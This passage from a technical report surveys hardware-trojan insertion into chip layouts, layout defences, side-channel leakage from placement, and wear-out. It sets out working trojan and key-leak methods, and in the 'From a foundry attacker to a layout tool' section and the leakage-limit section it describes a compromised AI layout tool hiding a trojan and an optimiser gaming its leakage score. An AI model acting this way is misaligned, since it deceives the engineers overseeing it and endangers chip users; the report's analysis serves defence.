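Knechtel and colleagues ran a contest to test whether designers can keep such circuits out by improving the layout. They used commercial design software and ASAP7, a free academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Fourteen teams registered, and four passed the qualifying round, which required a valid and improved layout for all six test circuits. The 23 designers on these four teams spent an estimated 3,240 hours on the work. Three experts in chip design and hardware security played the attackers and spent about 1,080 hours.

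The test circuits were AES-128, four other ciphers and the hash function SHA-256. For each circuit, the attackers wrote two trojans that leaked secret data, two that caused faults and two that wasted power, making 36 in total. In each pair, one trojan connected to randomly chosen sensitive registers and the other to registers that lay close together. Every trojan had between 25 and 46 cells, less than 0.5% of the cells in the circuit it attacked.

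The defenders' layouts had to be free of DRC and timing violations and keep the original's logic function and sensitive registers. The ban on filler cells applied to both sides and also covered spare cells, unused gates that engineers keep for late repairs. The organisers accepted 247 submissions. They rejected 173 for failing additional design checks, such as one for wires that lead nowhere, and 36 for DRC violations.

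All four teams first shrank the chip outline and later shifted cells to break up exploitable regions. Some also added buffers, longer wires or extra logic. The winning team used Bayesian optimisation to search over tool settings much as DSO.ai does. Final occupancy ranged from 91% to 95% for SHA-256 and from 67% to 90% for AES-128, the largest circuit. No team got rid of all the open sites or free tracks in any circuit.

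The attackers treated each trojan as an engineering change order and let a commercial layout program fit it in automatically. Their cautious mode left the existing cells alone. Their most aggressive mode could also free up space and rearrange cells, a step Trippel and colleagues had considered very difficult. The defences often stopped the milder modes completely, but the aggressive mode placed all 36 trojans in the final layouts of all four teams, though this usually caused design-rule or timing violations.

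A layout with no exploitable regions can still be vulnerable to trojans, as one result for the cipher CAST shows. The winning team had reduced the number of exploitable regions in that layout to zero, and the two milder modes failed. But the aggressive mode inserted a data-leaking trojan without any DRC violations, because many smaller gaps remained and the layout program could combine them by moving cells.

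After the contest, the attackers developed 12 automated modes and tried them on the final layouts of the three best teams. With 36 trojans and three teams, there were 108 combinations. The table gives the best outcome for each, and a layout with several kinds of violation counts in several rows:

| Best outcome, out of 108 | Contest methods | Extended methods |
|---|---|---|
| DRC violations | 96 | 90 |
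| Signals both too late and too early | 65 | 0 |
| Signals either too late or too early | 29 | 21 |
| Clock-network or signal-quality violations | 18 | 5 |
| No violations | 1 | 18 |

Insertions without any violation therefore rose from about 1% to 17%. Nine of the 18 were in the winning team's layouts, where the contest methods had produced none. The team's defences worked less well against new attack methods than against those it faced during the contest.

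The contest favoured the defenders, who could revise their layouts and study the altered versions they got back, while the organisers did not let the attackers improve their methods. The follow-up favoured the attackers, who improved their methods while the layouts stayed the same. Neither figure measures what would happen if both sides kept adapting.

The attackers also repaired some layouts by hand, mainly by shifting cells from crowded areas into emptier ones nearby. They judged a layout with more than about 30 DRC violations too difficult to fix completely. With the extended methods, they could repair around 81% of the cases with DRC violations and all of those with timing violations. Adding the 18 clean insertions to 81% of the other 90 gives about 91 of 108 (84%) that were clean or repairable, compared with 45% for the contest methods. Knechtel and colleagues present these totals as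 what repair could achieve, based on a number of trials, so they are less certain than the automated counts.

An attacker at a foundry would also have to avoid suspicion from colleagues. Each automated attempt took only tens of minutes, whereas laying out one of the larger circuits again could take hours. But the organisers told the attackers which registers were sensitive and what the timing limits were, which someone at a real foundry would have to obtain or work out from the layout.

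Nobody manufactured the contest layouts, and the trojans were not designed to escape tests on finished chips. Separately, researchers had already shown that the method works in silicon by making a 65-nanometre chip with a key-leaking trojan inserted through a change order. The study is good evidence that a skilled attacker can often fit a small circuit into a carefully hardened layout without breaking design rules, but it does not show how often such a chip would escape detection later.

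### Denser placement

The easiest defence is to leave less empty space, and ordinary layout programs already have settings for this. Trippel and colleagues made 60 layouts of a small open-source processor, the OR1200, using three densities, four clock speeds and five limits on how slowly signals may change. Higher density clearly reduced the number of large open regions, but some remained even in the densest layouts. The other two settings helped only a little.

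At 90% density, the layout program has little space to enlarge gates or add buffers, which can make it nearly impossible to meet the timing limits. A higher clock speed or sharper signals increase power consumption.

A more selective method fills only the sites near sensitive logic. Its filler cells can be tested later, so an attacker cannot remove them unnoticed, as they could ordinary fillers. On three designs, this reduced the number of possible attacks but left usable gaps towards the edge of the layout. Of all the defences that Trippel and colleagues examined, even those that worked left tens to thousands of ways to add a trojan.

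In the contest, the aggressive mode inserted trojans even into layouts that were more than 90% full, which contradicts the claim in several earlier papers that no trojan fits above a certain occupancy. High occupancy therefore does not prove that a layout is safe, although it slows an attacker down and makes the attack more likely to cause violations.

### Logic locking

A designer can fill the empty space with gates that the chip needs. TroLLoc does this through logic locking, which adds gates whose behaviour depends on secret bits. A locked gate might act as AND when its bit is 0 and as NAND when it is 1. The foundry sees the gate but not the bit, which the design company loads after manufacture. An attacker therefore cannot safely delete the gate, and does not know whether a sensitive register holds a value or its opposite.

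The program first locks the registers that the designer has marked as sensitive, then fills most of the remaining space with further locks. With all sizes measured in placement sites, the number it can add in this second stage is:

locks = open sites ÷ (inverter + multiplexer + flip-flop + reserve), rounded down

The multiplexer selects between the two behaviours, the flip-flop stores the secret bit, and the reserve leaves space to fix the timing. In the layout for the Camellia cipher, the method raised occupancy from 49.5% to 98.9% and cut the number of open sites from 33,919 to 753.

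Across 12 circuits, Wang and colleagues reduced open sites by about 90% on average without causing any DRC violations. Power consumption rose by about 18%. The circuit with the worst timing missed its deadline by 3.1% of the clock period, so it would have to run slightly slower.

They then tried to insert nine trojans from the contest. They counted an insertion as impractical if it caused more than 25 DRC violations or very large timing violations. One version of TroLLoc made seven of the insertions harder, and four of those seven impractical. A second version, which uses a different type of gate, made eight harder and six impractical. It did better although its layouts were often slightly less full, which is further evidence that occupancy is not the only factor.

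An attacker might try to recover the secret bits from the structure of the circuit. Wang and colleagues tested this with MuxLink, a machine-learning attack on locked circuits. On 10 of the 12 circuits, its guesses were correct 45–53% of the time, about the same as chance. It scored higher on the two smallest circuits but left most of their bits undecided.

Eslami, Johara and colleagues (2025) object in *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* that locking requires a tamper-proof memory for the secret bits, which adds cost and complicates the floorplan. The trojan tests of TroLLoc also used the original contest methods. The extended methods did much better against the contest layouts, so they would probably have done better against TroLLoc too.

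### Guarding the sensitive wires

Neither density nor locking reliably keeps out a trojan as small as A2. T-TER therefore protects the wires that a trojan would have to reach. It surrounds each sensitive wire with guard wires. An attacker then cannot connect to the sensitive wire, or run another wire directly beside it, without cutting or moving a guard wire.

The guards only work if someone can detect changes to them. Engineers can check the finished chip by sending a sharp electrical pulse down a guard wire and measuring the reflections, which depend on the wire's length and bends. Trippel and colleagues used ICAS to assess the defence on an open-source chip design and report that the defence stops both the analogue and digital versions of A2, with about 1% overhead.

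This is a small overhead for stopping the trojan that other layout defences handle worst. But the designer must first identify every sensitive wire, which is still partly manual, and somebody must measure the guards after manufacture. Wang and colleagues point out that the evaluation covers only A2. A trojan that only wastes power, for instance, might not need to touch a guarded wire. Trippel and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by adding the guard wires first and then filling the open sites.

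### Removing every exploitable region

The 2025 flow by Eslami and colleagues is designed to avoid the usual overheads. It first shrinks the layout as far as the timing and design rules allow. It then finds runs of at least 20 empty sites and moves nearby cells into them, by small horizontal steps if possible and to a neighbouring row if not.

The method removed every exploitable region from 12 test circuits at 45 nanometres. SPARX needed the most changes, at 58 cells. On average, a combined score for power, speed, area and routing changed by 0.13%, which is within the layout program's normal variation. The method also worked on a much larger design with 64 processors and 360,000 cells.

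Ordinary optimisation had already filled 94–98% of each of the 12 layouts before the security step began, leaving between 1 and 15 exploitable regions in each. A layout tool that reduces area well, whether or not it uses AI, may therefore leave a foundry attacker much less room even if its score includes no security term.

However, Eslami and colleagues did not try to insert any trojans. They argue that free wiring is irrelevant once no run of 20 sites remains, but the attack on the CAST layout succeeded under that condition. They also criticise an earlier defence because an attacker could reverse its cell movements and recover the space. The same objection seems to apply to their own method, since someone at the foundry could move the 58 cells in SPARX back. Their layouts are fuller than the contest's CAST layouts, which reached at most 88%, so they may resist trojans better, but only an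 insertion test would show whether they do.

### From a foundry attacker to a layout tool

All these defences are designed for attacks that come after a trustworthy layout stage. A compromised AI tool, or an agent that works against its users, would act during layout and with far more freedom. It could reserve space for a trojan before placing anything else, arrange the other cells around it and enlarge the chip outline slightly if necessary. It would not need to search for gaps or repair a crowded layout by hand.

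The measures in this section are poor guides to the risk that the layout software itself inserts a trojan. A layout could have no exploitable regions because a trojan already occupies the space. TroLLoc adds its locks during layout, so the layout software has access to the correct behavior of each locked gate. Guard wires do not help if the program that draws them has already connected a trojan to the wire they surround.

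In another respect, the tool is in a weaker position than a foundry attacker, because its layout must still go through LVS and, if engineers run it, equivalence checking against the RTL.

The contest's defenders were closer to this position than its attackers. They could rearrange the whole layout and add cells, and the organisers then checked the result for design rules, timing and logic function. The 247 accepted submissions show that people with this much control can make extensive changes and still deliver a valid layout. But the defenders had no reason to hide a harmful function, and the attackers did not have to pass the equivalence check. The contest therefore does not measure how hard it would be to hide a harmful function in a layout that must also pass that check.

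## Information leaks created by placement and wiring

The designers' own gates and wires can leak a secret through a side channel even when they compute exactly what the RTL describes. Unlike a hardware trojan, such a leak does not need empty sites, free routing tracks or a way past the later checks. The layout affects how much energy each gate uses to switch, when it switches and how strongly the switching disturbs nearby gates.

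### Why power, radiation and delay depend on data

A wire has capacitance, which means that changing its voltage takes electric charge. A gate has to charge the wire when a bit goes from 0 to 1, and the charge drains away when the bit goes back. A bit that stays the same costs almost nothing. The power a chip draws therefore depends on which bits are changing, and so on the data. Perez and Pagliarini (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, give the usual formula:

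dynamic power = ½ × V² × F × C + F × E

Switching power depends on the supply voltage, the number of switches per second, the total capacitance that the gates drive, and the energy that the switching cells use internally. The capacitance includes that of the wires, so the layout tool changes the power when it reroutes a wire. At 1 volt, a wire with 10 femtofarads of capacitance takes 5 femtojoules per switch. If a detour doubles its capacitance, switching the same bit takes 10 femtojoules.

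Some secure circuits represent each bit by a pair of wires, exactly one of which switches in each clock cycle. This hides the bit only if switching either wire takes the same energy. If one wire has a capacitance of 10 femtofarads and the other has 12, a 0 takes 5 femtojoules and a 1 takes 6. *Hardware Masking, Revisited* (De Cnudde, Ender and Moradi, 2018) notes that this balance is difficult to achieve and becomes harder in newer manufacturing processes.

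Delay can also depend on data. Two wires that run side by side have capacitance between them. If they switch in opposite directions at once, more charge has to move than if they switch together, and both signals slow down. The delay on one wire therefore reveals something about the signal on its neighbour. De Cnudde and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Giechaskiel and Eguro used this effect to leak information between long wires in an FPGA.

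Gates that are far apart can still interact through the power grid. When a large group of gates switches, its current lowers the supply voltage for other gates. Those gates then switch more slowly and draw current in a different pattern.

The same currents create an electromagnetic field whose shape depends on their path through the metal. In *EM SCA White-box Analysis Based Reduced Leakage Cell Design and Pre-Silicon Evaluation*, Das, Nath and colleagues (2022) changed the layout of library cells to reduce electromagnetic leakage. Transistors also emit photons when they switch. According to *Photonic side channel analyzer* (2025), placement and routing affect how this light spreads and how an attacker can detect it.

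Differential power analysis, which Kocher and colleagues published in 1999, combines many power traces because a single trace rarely shows a key bit directly. Each trace is a series of power measurements taken during one encryption. The attacker guesses a small part of the key and uses that guess to predict one bit inside the cipher for every trace. The attacker then compares the average of the traces where that bit should be 0 with the average of those where it should be 1. A clear difference shows that the guess is probably right, because wrong guesses sort the traces almost at random and leave the averages nearly equal. An AES-128 key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so guessing one byte at a time takes at most 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

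### Masking and coupled wires

Masking is a defence that makes these averages equal. Suppose x is a secret bit. The circuit takes a random bit a and computes b = a XOR x, which is 1 when a and x differ. It then works on a and b, called shares, and never on x itself. In a simple model, each share adds one unit of power when it is 1, so the power is a + b plus noise:

| x | a | b | a + b | a·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
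| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is 0 or 2 when x = 0 and always 1 when x = 1. The mean is 1 in both cases, so the average trace does not depend on x.

Masking a secret bit x with two random shares, a and b, where x = a ⊕ b, works only if the power of one share does not depend on the other. If the layout tool runs the wires for a and b side by side, coupling between them can add a term c·a·b to the total power a + b, where c is the strength of the coupling. For x = 0, a·b is 1 half of the time, so the mean power rises from 1 to 1 + c/2. For x = 1, a·b is always 0 and the mean stays at 1. The means differ by c/2, so averaging enough power traces reveals x. The coupling does not change the gates or connections, so LVS and equivalence checking give the same results with or without it.

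Even without coupling, the variance of the values depends on x, because the sum varies when x = 0 but not when x = 1. Engineers call a difference in the means first-order leakage and a difference in the variance second-order leakage. Two shares protect only against first-order leakage. Second-order attacks are more sensitive to noise, so they can need far more traces on a noisy chip.

A late signal can also undo masking. *Does Coupling Affect the Security of Masked Implementations?* (De Cnudde, Bilgin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a circuit that replaces the random mask M1 on a secret Z with another random mask, M2, by computing ((Z XOR M1) XOR M2) XOR M1. The final result is Z XOR M2, which is still masked. But if M2 arrives late and its wire is still at 0, the last gate briefly outputs Z.

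Threshold implementations, a stricter form of masking, prevent this by never giving any sub-circuit all the shares. A sub-circuit that lacks one share cannot compute the secret, however late its inputs arrive. The method needs at least three shares for the simplest nonlinear functions. The security proof assumes that the sub-circuits do not influence each other electrically, but coupling violates that assumption.

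### The leakage t-test

To tell a real difference in means from noise, evaluators usually apply Welch's t-test, which Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2011), in *A testing methodology for side channel resistance validation*, proposed for this purpose. In the most common version, they record one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs. For each point in time, they calculate:

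t = (mean₁ − mean₂) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here, s is a group's standard deviation and n is its number of traces. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, testers conclude that the chip leaks.

Suppose c is 0.02, so that the means for x = 0 and x = 1 differ by 0.01, and each group has a total standard deviation of 1. With n traces in each group, t reaches 4.5 when:

n = 2 × (4.5 ÷ 0.01)² = 405,000

If the 1 covers only measurement noise, the random masks add variance for x = 0, and the number of traces needed rises to about 610,000. Halving the difference quadruples this number, so it grows quickly as the coupling weakens.

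With a large number of traces and no leak, noise alone pushes t past the threshold at a given point about 7 times in a million. Over 10,000 independent points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 7%. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, warns of false alarms and missed leaks, and objects that people sometimes use the test to declare a design "safe" without defining the word. A device can also fail even if nobody can recover its key, because Goodwill and colleagues designed the test to fail any device that shows significant leakage of sensitive information.

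### Measured effects of layout

The 2017 coupling study tested placement directly by placing and routing the same netlist, a threshold implementation of the small cipher KATAN-32, twice on an FPGA. The normal layout showed no leakage, but leakage appeared when De Cnudde, Bilgin and colleagues forced the three shares into one corner of the chip. They describe the effect as marginal and leave open whether it is enough to recover a key. They could not identify the exact cause, partly because the FPGA's internal structure is not public.

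*Hardware Masking, Revisited* found leakage even when the shares were far apart. De Cnudde, Ender and Moradi built four identical blocks on an FPGA, spaced apart and with no shared wiring. Each active block processed one share. With two shares, they detected first-order leakage using 100 million traces, most clearly at high supply voltages. Moving the blocks closer together made little difference. They attribute the leak to the shared power supply, because the current one block draws changes the voltage at the other.

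Higher temperatures, a faster clock and larger blocks all made the leak easier to detect. It was harder to detect with three or four shares, and the researchers doubled the number of traces to 200 million. The results hardly changed when they tried three routes for one wire, two of which created unused electrical paths to a wire from the other share. This is weak evidence about routing in general because they varied only one wire in a large circuit.

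The same study tested four masked AES designs, which used two published schemes with two or three shares each. All four showed first-order leakage within 100 million traces.

An attacker would often find it easier to exploit the expected second-order leakage, which crossed the threshold after a few thousand traces in the two-share test blocks. *Reducing a Masked Implementation's Effective Security Order with Setup Manipulations* similarly notes that the coupling leaks in both studies were usually weaker than the leaks the theory already allowed, so the actual level of security did not change. But the paper shows that changes to the measurement set-up can amplify the coupling leaks.

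These experiments used FPGAs, which generally consume more power than chips made for a single purpose. De Cnudde, Ender and Moradi therefore expect supply coupling to be harder to observe in single-purpose chips. De Cnudde, Bilgin and colleagues, however, expect coupling to grow as transistors and wires shrink. Neither study shows how much leakage to expect from a modern processor chip.

Müller, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Leakage in Theory and Practice*, confirm that synthesis and layout can give masked FPGA designs flaws that are absent from the RTL. Even a gate-level check can't reveal some of them, because they depend on a particular placement and routing. The researchers observed such leaks in experiments and extended a verification program, PROLEAD, to find them.

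An AI placement tool could create such coupling by accident. Chen, Xue and colleagues write in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) that reinforcement-learning methods still train mainly on wire length. In a masked circuit, several shares often feed the same gates, so an optimiser can shorten the wires by placing those shares closer together. The KATAN-32 experiment did something similar on purpose, but none of these studies measured leakage in an AI-made layout.

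### Estimating leakage before manufacture

Designers can simulate power traces from a layout and apply the t-test to them. *Kalyna Block Cipher* (2026) did this for several versions of the Ukrainian cipher Kalyna, after placement and routing had produced a layout without violations. The simulation calculated one power value per nanosecond, or 100 per clock cycle. The unprotected version exceeded the test's threshold of 4.5. Randomising how the operations run, with or without masking, reduced the leakage. Adding a duplicate circuit to defend against deliberately induced errors increased it again.

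The result is clear evidence that a layout can leak even if it passes its checks, but it doesn't show that the layout caused the leak, because an unprotected cipher would probably leak in any layout. The paper also equates a t-value of 4.5 with 95% confidence, but for a single point the confidence is above 99.999%.

According to Dey and colleagues, layout-level simulation is the most accurate method before manufacture because it can include crosstalk and voltage drop. It is also slow. *Sweeping for Leakage in Masked Circuit Layouts* models the power grid's resistance, capacitance and inductance together with the logic. Dey and colleagues note that one such analysis covered only AND and XOR gates because larger designs needed too much computing. They also describe a faster tool that cut simulation time for a complete chip design by a factor of 110.

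Newer programs address different parts of the problem. *Vogls* (2026) is an open-source simulator that models glitches by calculating when each signal switches. *SPARC* (2026) looks for the causes of power leakage in processor designs. PoSyn, by Srivastava, Miftah and colleagues (2025), tries to reduce leakage during synthesis by choosing library cells for vulnerable parts of a circuit. PoSyn finishes before placement, so it cannot account for which wires will end up side by side.

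Some defences change the layout itself. Dey and colleagues list studies that added capacitors to the power grid or redesigned the grid so that power use and radiation leak less information. But most work on securing layouts has other aims. Eslami and colleagues, whose method removes runs of empty sites, mention power analysis only as a further threat to consider.

### A chip that leaks keys on purpose

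Perez and Pagliarini made a 65-nanometre chip with four encryption cores. Two ran AES-128, and two ran PRESENT, a small cipher used here with an 80-bit key. They first laid out the cores as an ordinary customer would. Then, acting as an attacker at the foundry, they added a trojan to each finished layout.

Each trojan contains an oscillator, a loop of gates that switches continuously. Two key bits at a time set its speed, and a faster oscillator draws more power, so the chip's power use takes one of four levels. The oscillator runs after an encryption finishes, when the core's own activity is low. An attacker can read the levels directly, without averaging thousands of traces.

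The table gives the researchers' estimates from the layouts, before they adjusted the oscillators slightly for the manufactured chip:

| Core | Clock | Sites filled, before and after | Total power, before and after | Increase in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, slow | 100 MHz | 75% and 78% | 1,660 and 1,720 µW | 3.6% |
| AES, fast | 1,000 MHz | 72% and 73% | 22,610 and 22,830 µW | 1.0% |
| PRESENT, slow | 95 MHz | 70% and 82% | 371 and 429 µW | 15.4% |
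| PRESENT, fast | 950 MHz | 69% and 80% | 3,785 and 4,015 µW | 6.1% |

The trojans used some of the timing margin but did not lower any core's speed. They stand out most in the PRESENT cores, which are much smaller. In a product, such a core would be one part of a large chip, so the extra power would be a much smaller share of the total.

All 25 packaged chips worked. The researchers loaded a key whose first eight bits were 11-10-01-00, ran an encryption and saw the four current levels in the expected order. They repeated the measurement three times for every core on every chip. In the fast AES core, the steps between levels were about 60 microamperes instead of the planned 200, because the nearest free sites were scattered and the oscillator needed longer wires. The four levels were still distinguishable on each individual chip.

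The conditions were favourable because only one core had power at a time, and the researchers controlled its clock and already knew the key. The signal survived the large manufacturing variation between these chips, but other active circuits could make it harder to read in a product.

The attack took 1 hour and 11 minutes of computing time, including 6 minutes to insert all four trojans. Laying out the original chip had taken more than 5 hours. These figures exclude the time needed to find the key registers in the layout, which depends on the attacker's skill.

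As with other foundry attacks, the changes came after the layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check. The cores still encrypted correctly, so they would pass a test that checks only their outputs. Perez and Pagliarini expect that taking the chip apart layer by layer would reveal the trojan because of its size and many connections.

### Accidental and planted leaks

That oscillator's purpose is obvious once someone finds it, because an encryption core does not need a loop of gates whose speed depends on the key. Other planted leaks look much more like ordinary design decisions.

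In *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (2019), Ghandali, Moos and colleagues slowed certain paths in a three-share threshold implementation of PRESENT. The masking works at the specified clock speed, but if an attacker runs the chip much faster, late signals upset the random distribution of the shares. The resulting errors cancel out, so the chip still encrypts correctly, but its power use depends on the key.

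The researchers made the design in two processes:

| | 90 nm chip | 65 nm chip |
|---|---|---|
| Traces without first-order leakage at 25 MHz | 50 million | 80 million |
| Clock speed that exposed the leak | 85 MHz | 50 MHz |
| Traces used to recover part of the key | about 25 million | 40 million |

A laboratory that tested these chips only at their specified speed would therefore have passed them. In principle, this trojan needs no new gates, only slightly slower transistors, but the prototypes did contain a few delay cells, which increased the cipher's area by less than 0.4%. Layout tools use such cells legitimately, for example to delay a signal that would otherwise arrive too early.

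These chips would still have seemed strangely slow to an attentive engineer. The unaltered circuit could have run at around a gigahertz, but the altered ones made errors above 33 and 56 megahertz. Timing analysis at 25 megahertz would find no violation, so the engineer would have to ask why the circuit had become so slow. Ghandali and colleagues had to slow it this much because the chips' input cells could not reliably carry a clock in the gigahertz range, so a much smaller delay could not have triggered the trojan. They expect that a more complex circuit, such as the AES S-box, would not need the added delay cells.

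If coupled wires carry two shares of a secret, the layout contains the same shapes whether an optimiser ran them side by side to save wire or an attacker did so to create a leak. Investigators would need other evidence to tell which happened, such as a script that forced the cells together.

They could also rerun a trusted copy of the tool with the same inputs, settings and random seed. If the tool normally gives repeatable results, a different layout would suggest tampering. An identical layout would not rule out that someone had manipulated the inputs or trained model that both runs used. The leak is equally harmful to the key's owner whatever its cause, but the cause matters for deciding whether to trust the tool's other layouts.

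### What a leakage limit at sign-off would need

Dey and colleagues call for security checks during and after layout, and a leakage test could be one of them. It would be harder to define than a design rule for wire width, because its result depends on the measurement conditions. In *Hardware Masking, Revisited*, an unaltered threshold implementation of PRESENT showed no first-order leakage in 200 million traces at 1.0 volt with a 1-ohm measuring resistor, but it leaked at 1.3 volts without the resistor.

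A limit would therefore have to specify an attacker. Someone with a stolen card may be able to record more traces than someone who can only observe a payment terminal for an hour. Some attackers can raise the voltage, heat the chip or speed up its clock, and some can look for second-order leakage. Others may not need physical access. De Cnudde and colleagues cite attacks that used sensors built inside an FPGA to measure its power use.

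The number of traces alone can reverse the result. With a difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1, 100,000 traces per group give an expected t-value of 2.2, which passes, and a million give 7.1, which fails. If a standard assumed a million traces per group, the largest acceptable difference would be:

4.5 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0064

With 100 million traces, it would be ten times smaller. Goodwill and colleagues address this by using about as many traces as a realistic attacker could collect, though someone still has to decide how many that is.

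The simulation also needs a noise model. Other circuits on the chip and the measuring equipment add noise to real traces, but a simulation contains only the noise that engineers put into it. If they add too little, harmless differences fail the leakage test, and if they add too much, the noise hides real leaks.

The measurement model would specify where and how often the attacker takes readings, and through which resistor, amplifier or probe. A simulation that calculates one value per nanosecond could miss the timing of much shorter glitches. The simulation would also have to include the power grid and the voltage regulator outside the chip, because supply coupling depends on both. The layout file lacks much of this information.

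An AI layout tool could exploit gaps in the model used to score its layouts. For example, developers might reward the tool for keeping shares apart, because distance is quick to calculate. The tool could then get a perfect score even though the shares still interact through the power supply, as they did in widely separated FPGA blocks. A more detailed simulation would be harder to exploit, but an optimiser that runs it thousands of times may still find layouts that leak only under conditions the simulation omits. Testing the final layout under voltages, clock speeds and noise levels that the tool had not used for its score would give engineers a more independent check.

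## Layouts that pass every check and wear out or fail early

A chip with no trojan or side-channel leak can still fail early because its wires and transistors wear out. Reliability limits should prevent this, but engineers set each limit for an assumed current, temperature and length of service. A chip that runs harder or hotter than they assumed can fail years early even though its layout passed every check.

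### Black's equation

Electromigration, in which a dense current gradually moves the metal atoms of a wire, ruined the earliest commercial integrated circuits after only three weeks of use. In 1969, J. R. Black published an equation that estimates how long a wire will survive it:

lifetime = A × J⁻ⁿ × exp(Eₐ ÷ kT)

J is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area. T is the temperature in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, the barrier an atom must overcome to move. Engineers find A, n and Eₐ by fitting the equation to experiments.

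With n = 2, doubling the current density multiplies the lifetime by 2⁻², so the wire lasts a quarter as long. With an activation energy of 0.9 electronvolts, warming the wire from 105 °C (378.15 K) to 115 °C (388.15 K) multiplies the lifetime by:

exp[(0.9 ÷ 0.00008617) × (1 ÷ 388.15 − 1 ÷ 378.15)] = exp(−0.71) ≈ 0.49

Ten degrees therefore cost about half the lifetime. A wire that suffers both changes lasts about an eighth as long.

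The equation summarises measurements and does not follow from a detailed physical model. Waiting ten years for a test wire to break is impractical, so laboratories test at high currents and temperatures for a short time and extrapolate, which magnifies small errors. If a laboratory tests at 300 °C and puts the activation energy at 0.9 electronvolts when it is really 0.8, its predicted lifetime at 105 °C will be 2.8 times too long.

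### When the workload changes

An electromigration check needs an estimate of the current in each wire, and the current in a power wire depends on how often the cells it feeds switch. Suppose the foundry's limit corresponds to ten years at 105 °C. Engineers assume a switching activity of 0.2, the default in the 7-nanometre layout contest, and the analysis puts one power wire at 80% of the limit. The chip then goes into a data centre that keeps it busy day and night, and the real activity is 0.4:

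| Conditions | Current density, as a share of the limit | Lifetime from Black's equation |
|---|---|---|
| Activity 0.2, 105 °C | 80% | 15.6 years |
| Activity 0.4, 105 °C | 160% | 3.9 years |
| Activity 0.4, 115 °C | 160% | 1.9 years |

All three rows describe the same layout, but the sign-off report covers only the first. The example counts only switching current, which doubles when activity doubles. Transistors also leak a little current when idle, so the real increase would be somewhat smaller.

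The last row is realistic because a busier chip also runs hotter. Heat is also uneven across the chip. If a layout tool puts two busy blocks side by side, the wires between them may run well above the temperature used for the whole chip in the electromigration check. Power analysis gives the watts for each block but not the temperatures, so finding such hot spots takes a separate thermal simulation with its own assumptions about the workload and cooling.

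### Ageing transistors and local voltage drop

Transistors also wear out. Electric charge gradually gets trapped in the thin oxide under the gate, which raises the voltage the transistor needs to switch on and makes it slower. The oxide can also break down completely when years in an electric field create a conducting path through it. Manufacturers allow for ageing by running chips more slowly than they could run when new.

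Timing analysis accounts for aging only if engineers supply delays for aged transistors or tighten the clock limit. None of the nine corners in the AES course represents an old chip.

Schaumont's path through the AES S-box had a delay of 3.51 nanoseconds and a slack of 1.36, so it could slow by about 39% before its signal arrived late. If another tool made the gates smaller to save area, and the signal arrived at 4.82 nanoseconds, the slack would be only 0.05. The path would still pass because its slack is positive, but it would fail once ageing slowed it by about 1%.

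A low supply voltage uses up the same slack, and so does heat, which makes charge move less freely through the transistors. Dey and colleagues describe attackers who run a circuit that draws a lot of power, such as a group of oscillators, to lower the voltage in one part of a chip and cause errors. An ordinary program that makes many neighbouring gates switch at once could do the same on a smaller scale.

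A static voltage-drop check would miss such a burst of switching. If the burst briefly drew 100 times the average current through the same resistance, the worst drop in the AES block would rise from 0.8 to 80 millivolts, or 5% of the supply, the top of the usual industry range. Capacitors near the cells would supply part of that current, so finding the actual drop requires a simulation that follows current over time under a realistic workload.

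These problems can reinforce one another. As electromigration thins a power wire, its resistance rises and the voltage at the cells it supplies falls, while the transistors in those cells slow with age.

### An optimiser with margin to spend

Wide power wires and large gates take up area, and large gates also use more power. A typical score for a layout tool does not reward reliability beyond the required minimum, so an optimiser can improve its score by removing any margin that adds area or reduces speed. A thorough search can do this without any harmful intent.

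A limit on each wire does not restrict how many wires can be close to that limit. Suppose a wire exactly at the limit has a one-in-a-million chance of failing within ten years, and failures are independent. A layout with 1,000 such wires and one with 100,000 both pass, but the chance of losing at least one of these wires in that time is 0.1% for the first and 9.5% for the second.

Human engineers can trim safety margins too, but some leave more margin than the rules require because of their experience. An AI tool will leave that extra margin only if someone writes it into the constraints. Translating it into constraints can also go wrong. The chip-design researcher Igor Markov says in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that engineers sometimes specify power networks only in ordinary language, and that turning such informal descriptions into formal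 ones is among AI's biggest successes. If a model wrote down an average current where the engineer meant a peak, a power grid too weak for the peak would pass the checks.

Optimisation can also make a chip last longer. Synopsys reports power reductions of up to 25% for customers of its DSO.ai tool. If the current in unchanged wires fell by 25%, their lifetime under Black's equation would be 1 ÷ 0.75² ≈ 1.8 times as long, before counting the benefit of a cooler chip. The gain would disappear if the tool also made the wires 25% narrower.

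The evidence on AI-made layouts does not show which effect is larger. Neither the 2021 AlphaChip paper nor *EGGPlacer* measured how long a chip lasts, so early failure is a plausible result of AI optimisation that these studies have not shown. A direct test would be to manufacture the same circuit from an AI-made and a human-made layout, then run both chips at high temperature under the same workload until they fail.

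### Legal shapes that print badly

A foundry prints a layout with light whose wavelength is much longer than the smallest shapes. Light from neighbouring edges interferes, so a shape that meets the width and spacing rules can still come out broken, too thin or joined to another. Engineers call these places lithographic hotspots, although they have nothing to do with heat. DRC misses them because its rules cannot cover every combination of nearby corners, bends and line ends.

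Poor printing can also shorten a chip's life. If a wire comes out 20% narrower than drawn, its current density rises by 25% and its lifetime, according to Black's equation, falls to 64% of the planned value. The electromigration check would have used the width in the layout file.

The most reliable way to find hotspots is to simulate the printing, including the small variations in a real factory. This takes so long that researchers have trained neural networks to recognise hotspots in pictures of small pieces of layout. The networks are much faster, but they can be fooled.

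#### Changing the layout to hide a defect

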